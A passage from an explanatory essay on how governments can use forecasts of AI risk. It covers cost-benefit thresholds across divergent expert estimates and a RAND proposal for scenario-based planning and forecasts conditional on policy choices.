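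One reply is that governments can't avoid judging how likely these events are. A government that decides against regulating AI because the danger is speculative has judged that danger's probability, though it hasn't written down a number. Governments also prepare for wars and terrorist attacks that have few close precedents. These points justify some preparation, but they don't make a particular estimate such as 3% reliable enough to determine how much to prepare.

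The objection is also much stronger for forecasts of human extinction than for forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, which governments can check and use in their plans.

How much the exact number matters depends on the policy. Suppose that a measure would certainly prevent a catastrophe. It is worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe is higher than

cost of the measure ÷ loss it would prevent

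In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A preventive measure is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is higher than the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If the loss is 10,000 times the cost, this threshold is 0.01% and both groups should support the measure. If the loss is twice the cost, the threshold is 50% and both should oppose it. If the loss is 100 times the cost, the threshold is 1%, which lies between their estimates, so the worried group should support the measure and the sceptics should oppose it.

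Governments can therefore choose many policies without settling who is right. But because extinction would be an almost unlimited loss, this reasoning could make nearly any precaution seem worthwhile, and Sarma and colleagues warn against taking it that far. Precautions can also fail or create new dangers.

### Using forecasts to build scenarios

In a 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues propose using forecasts mainly to choose which scenarios to plan for. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for AI in the same way. Governments would pick futures that are plausible, important and difficult to handle, including some in which AGI arrives very soon.

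They recommend starting with measures useful in most of these futures, such as hiring technical experts, testing AI systems independently and tracking their capabilities. Other policies should respond to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to a model's capabilities before it is released, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Help for workers can depend on actual job losses and wages, but governments need to set up the programmes in advance. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts are.

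The report also suggests events that should make governments reconsider plans that assume advanced AI will arrive late. These include AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues don't want these events to trigger policies automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other tests that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy.

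This approach doesn't need such precise forecasts, but it still depends on which experts are chosen. A panel of AI developers might consider different futures plausible enough to plan for than a panel of economists would. Taking scenarios from several fields is safer than averaging the probabilities each field assigns, because a future that only one group expects stays on the list. But the list can't grow indefinitely, since each scenario takes time and money to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready.

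They argue that forecasts would be more useful to governments if each one showed what difference a decision would make. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a policy would change that chance. Forecasters could estimate the chance both with the policy and without it. Two experts who put a risk at 20% and 2% might still agree that a certain safety test would halve it. Such forecasts are harder to score, because the government will either adopt the policy or not, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.
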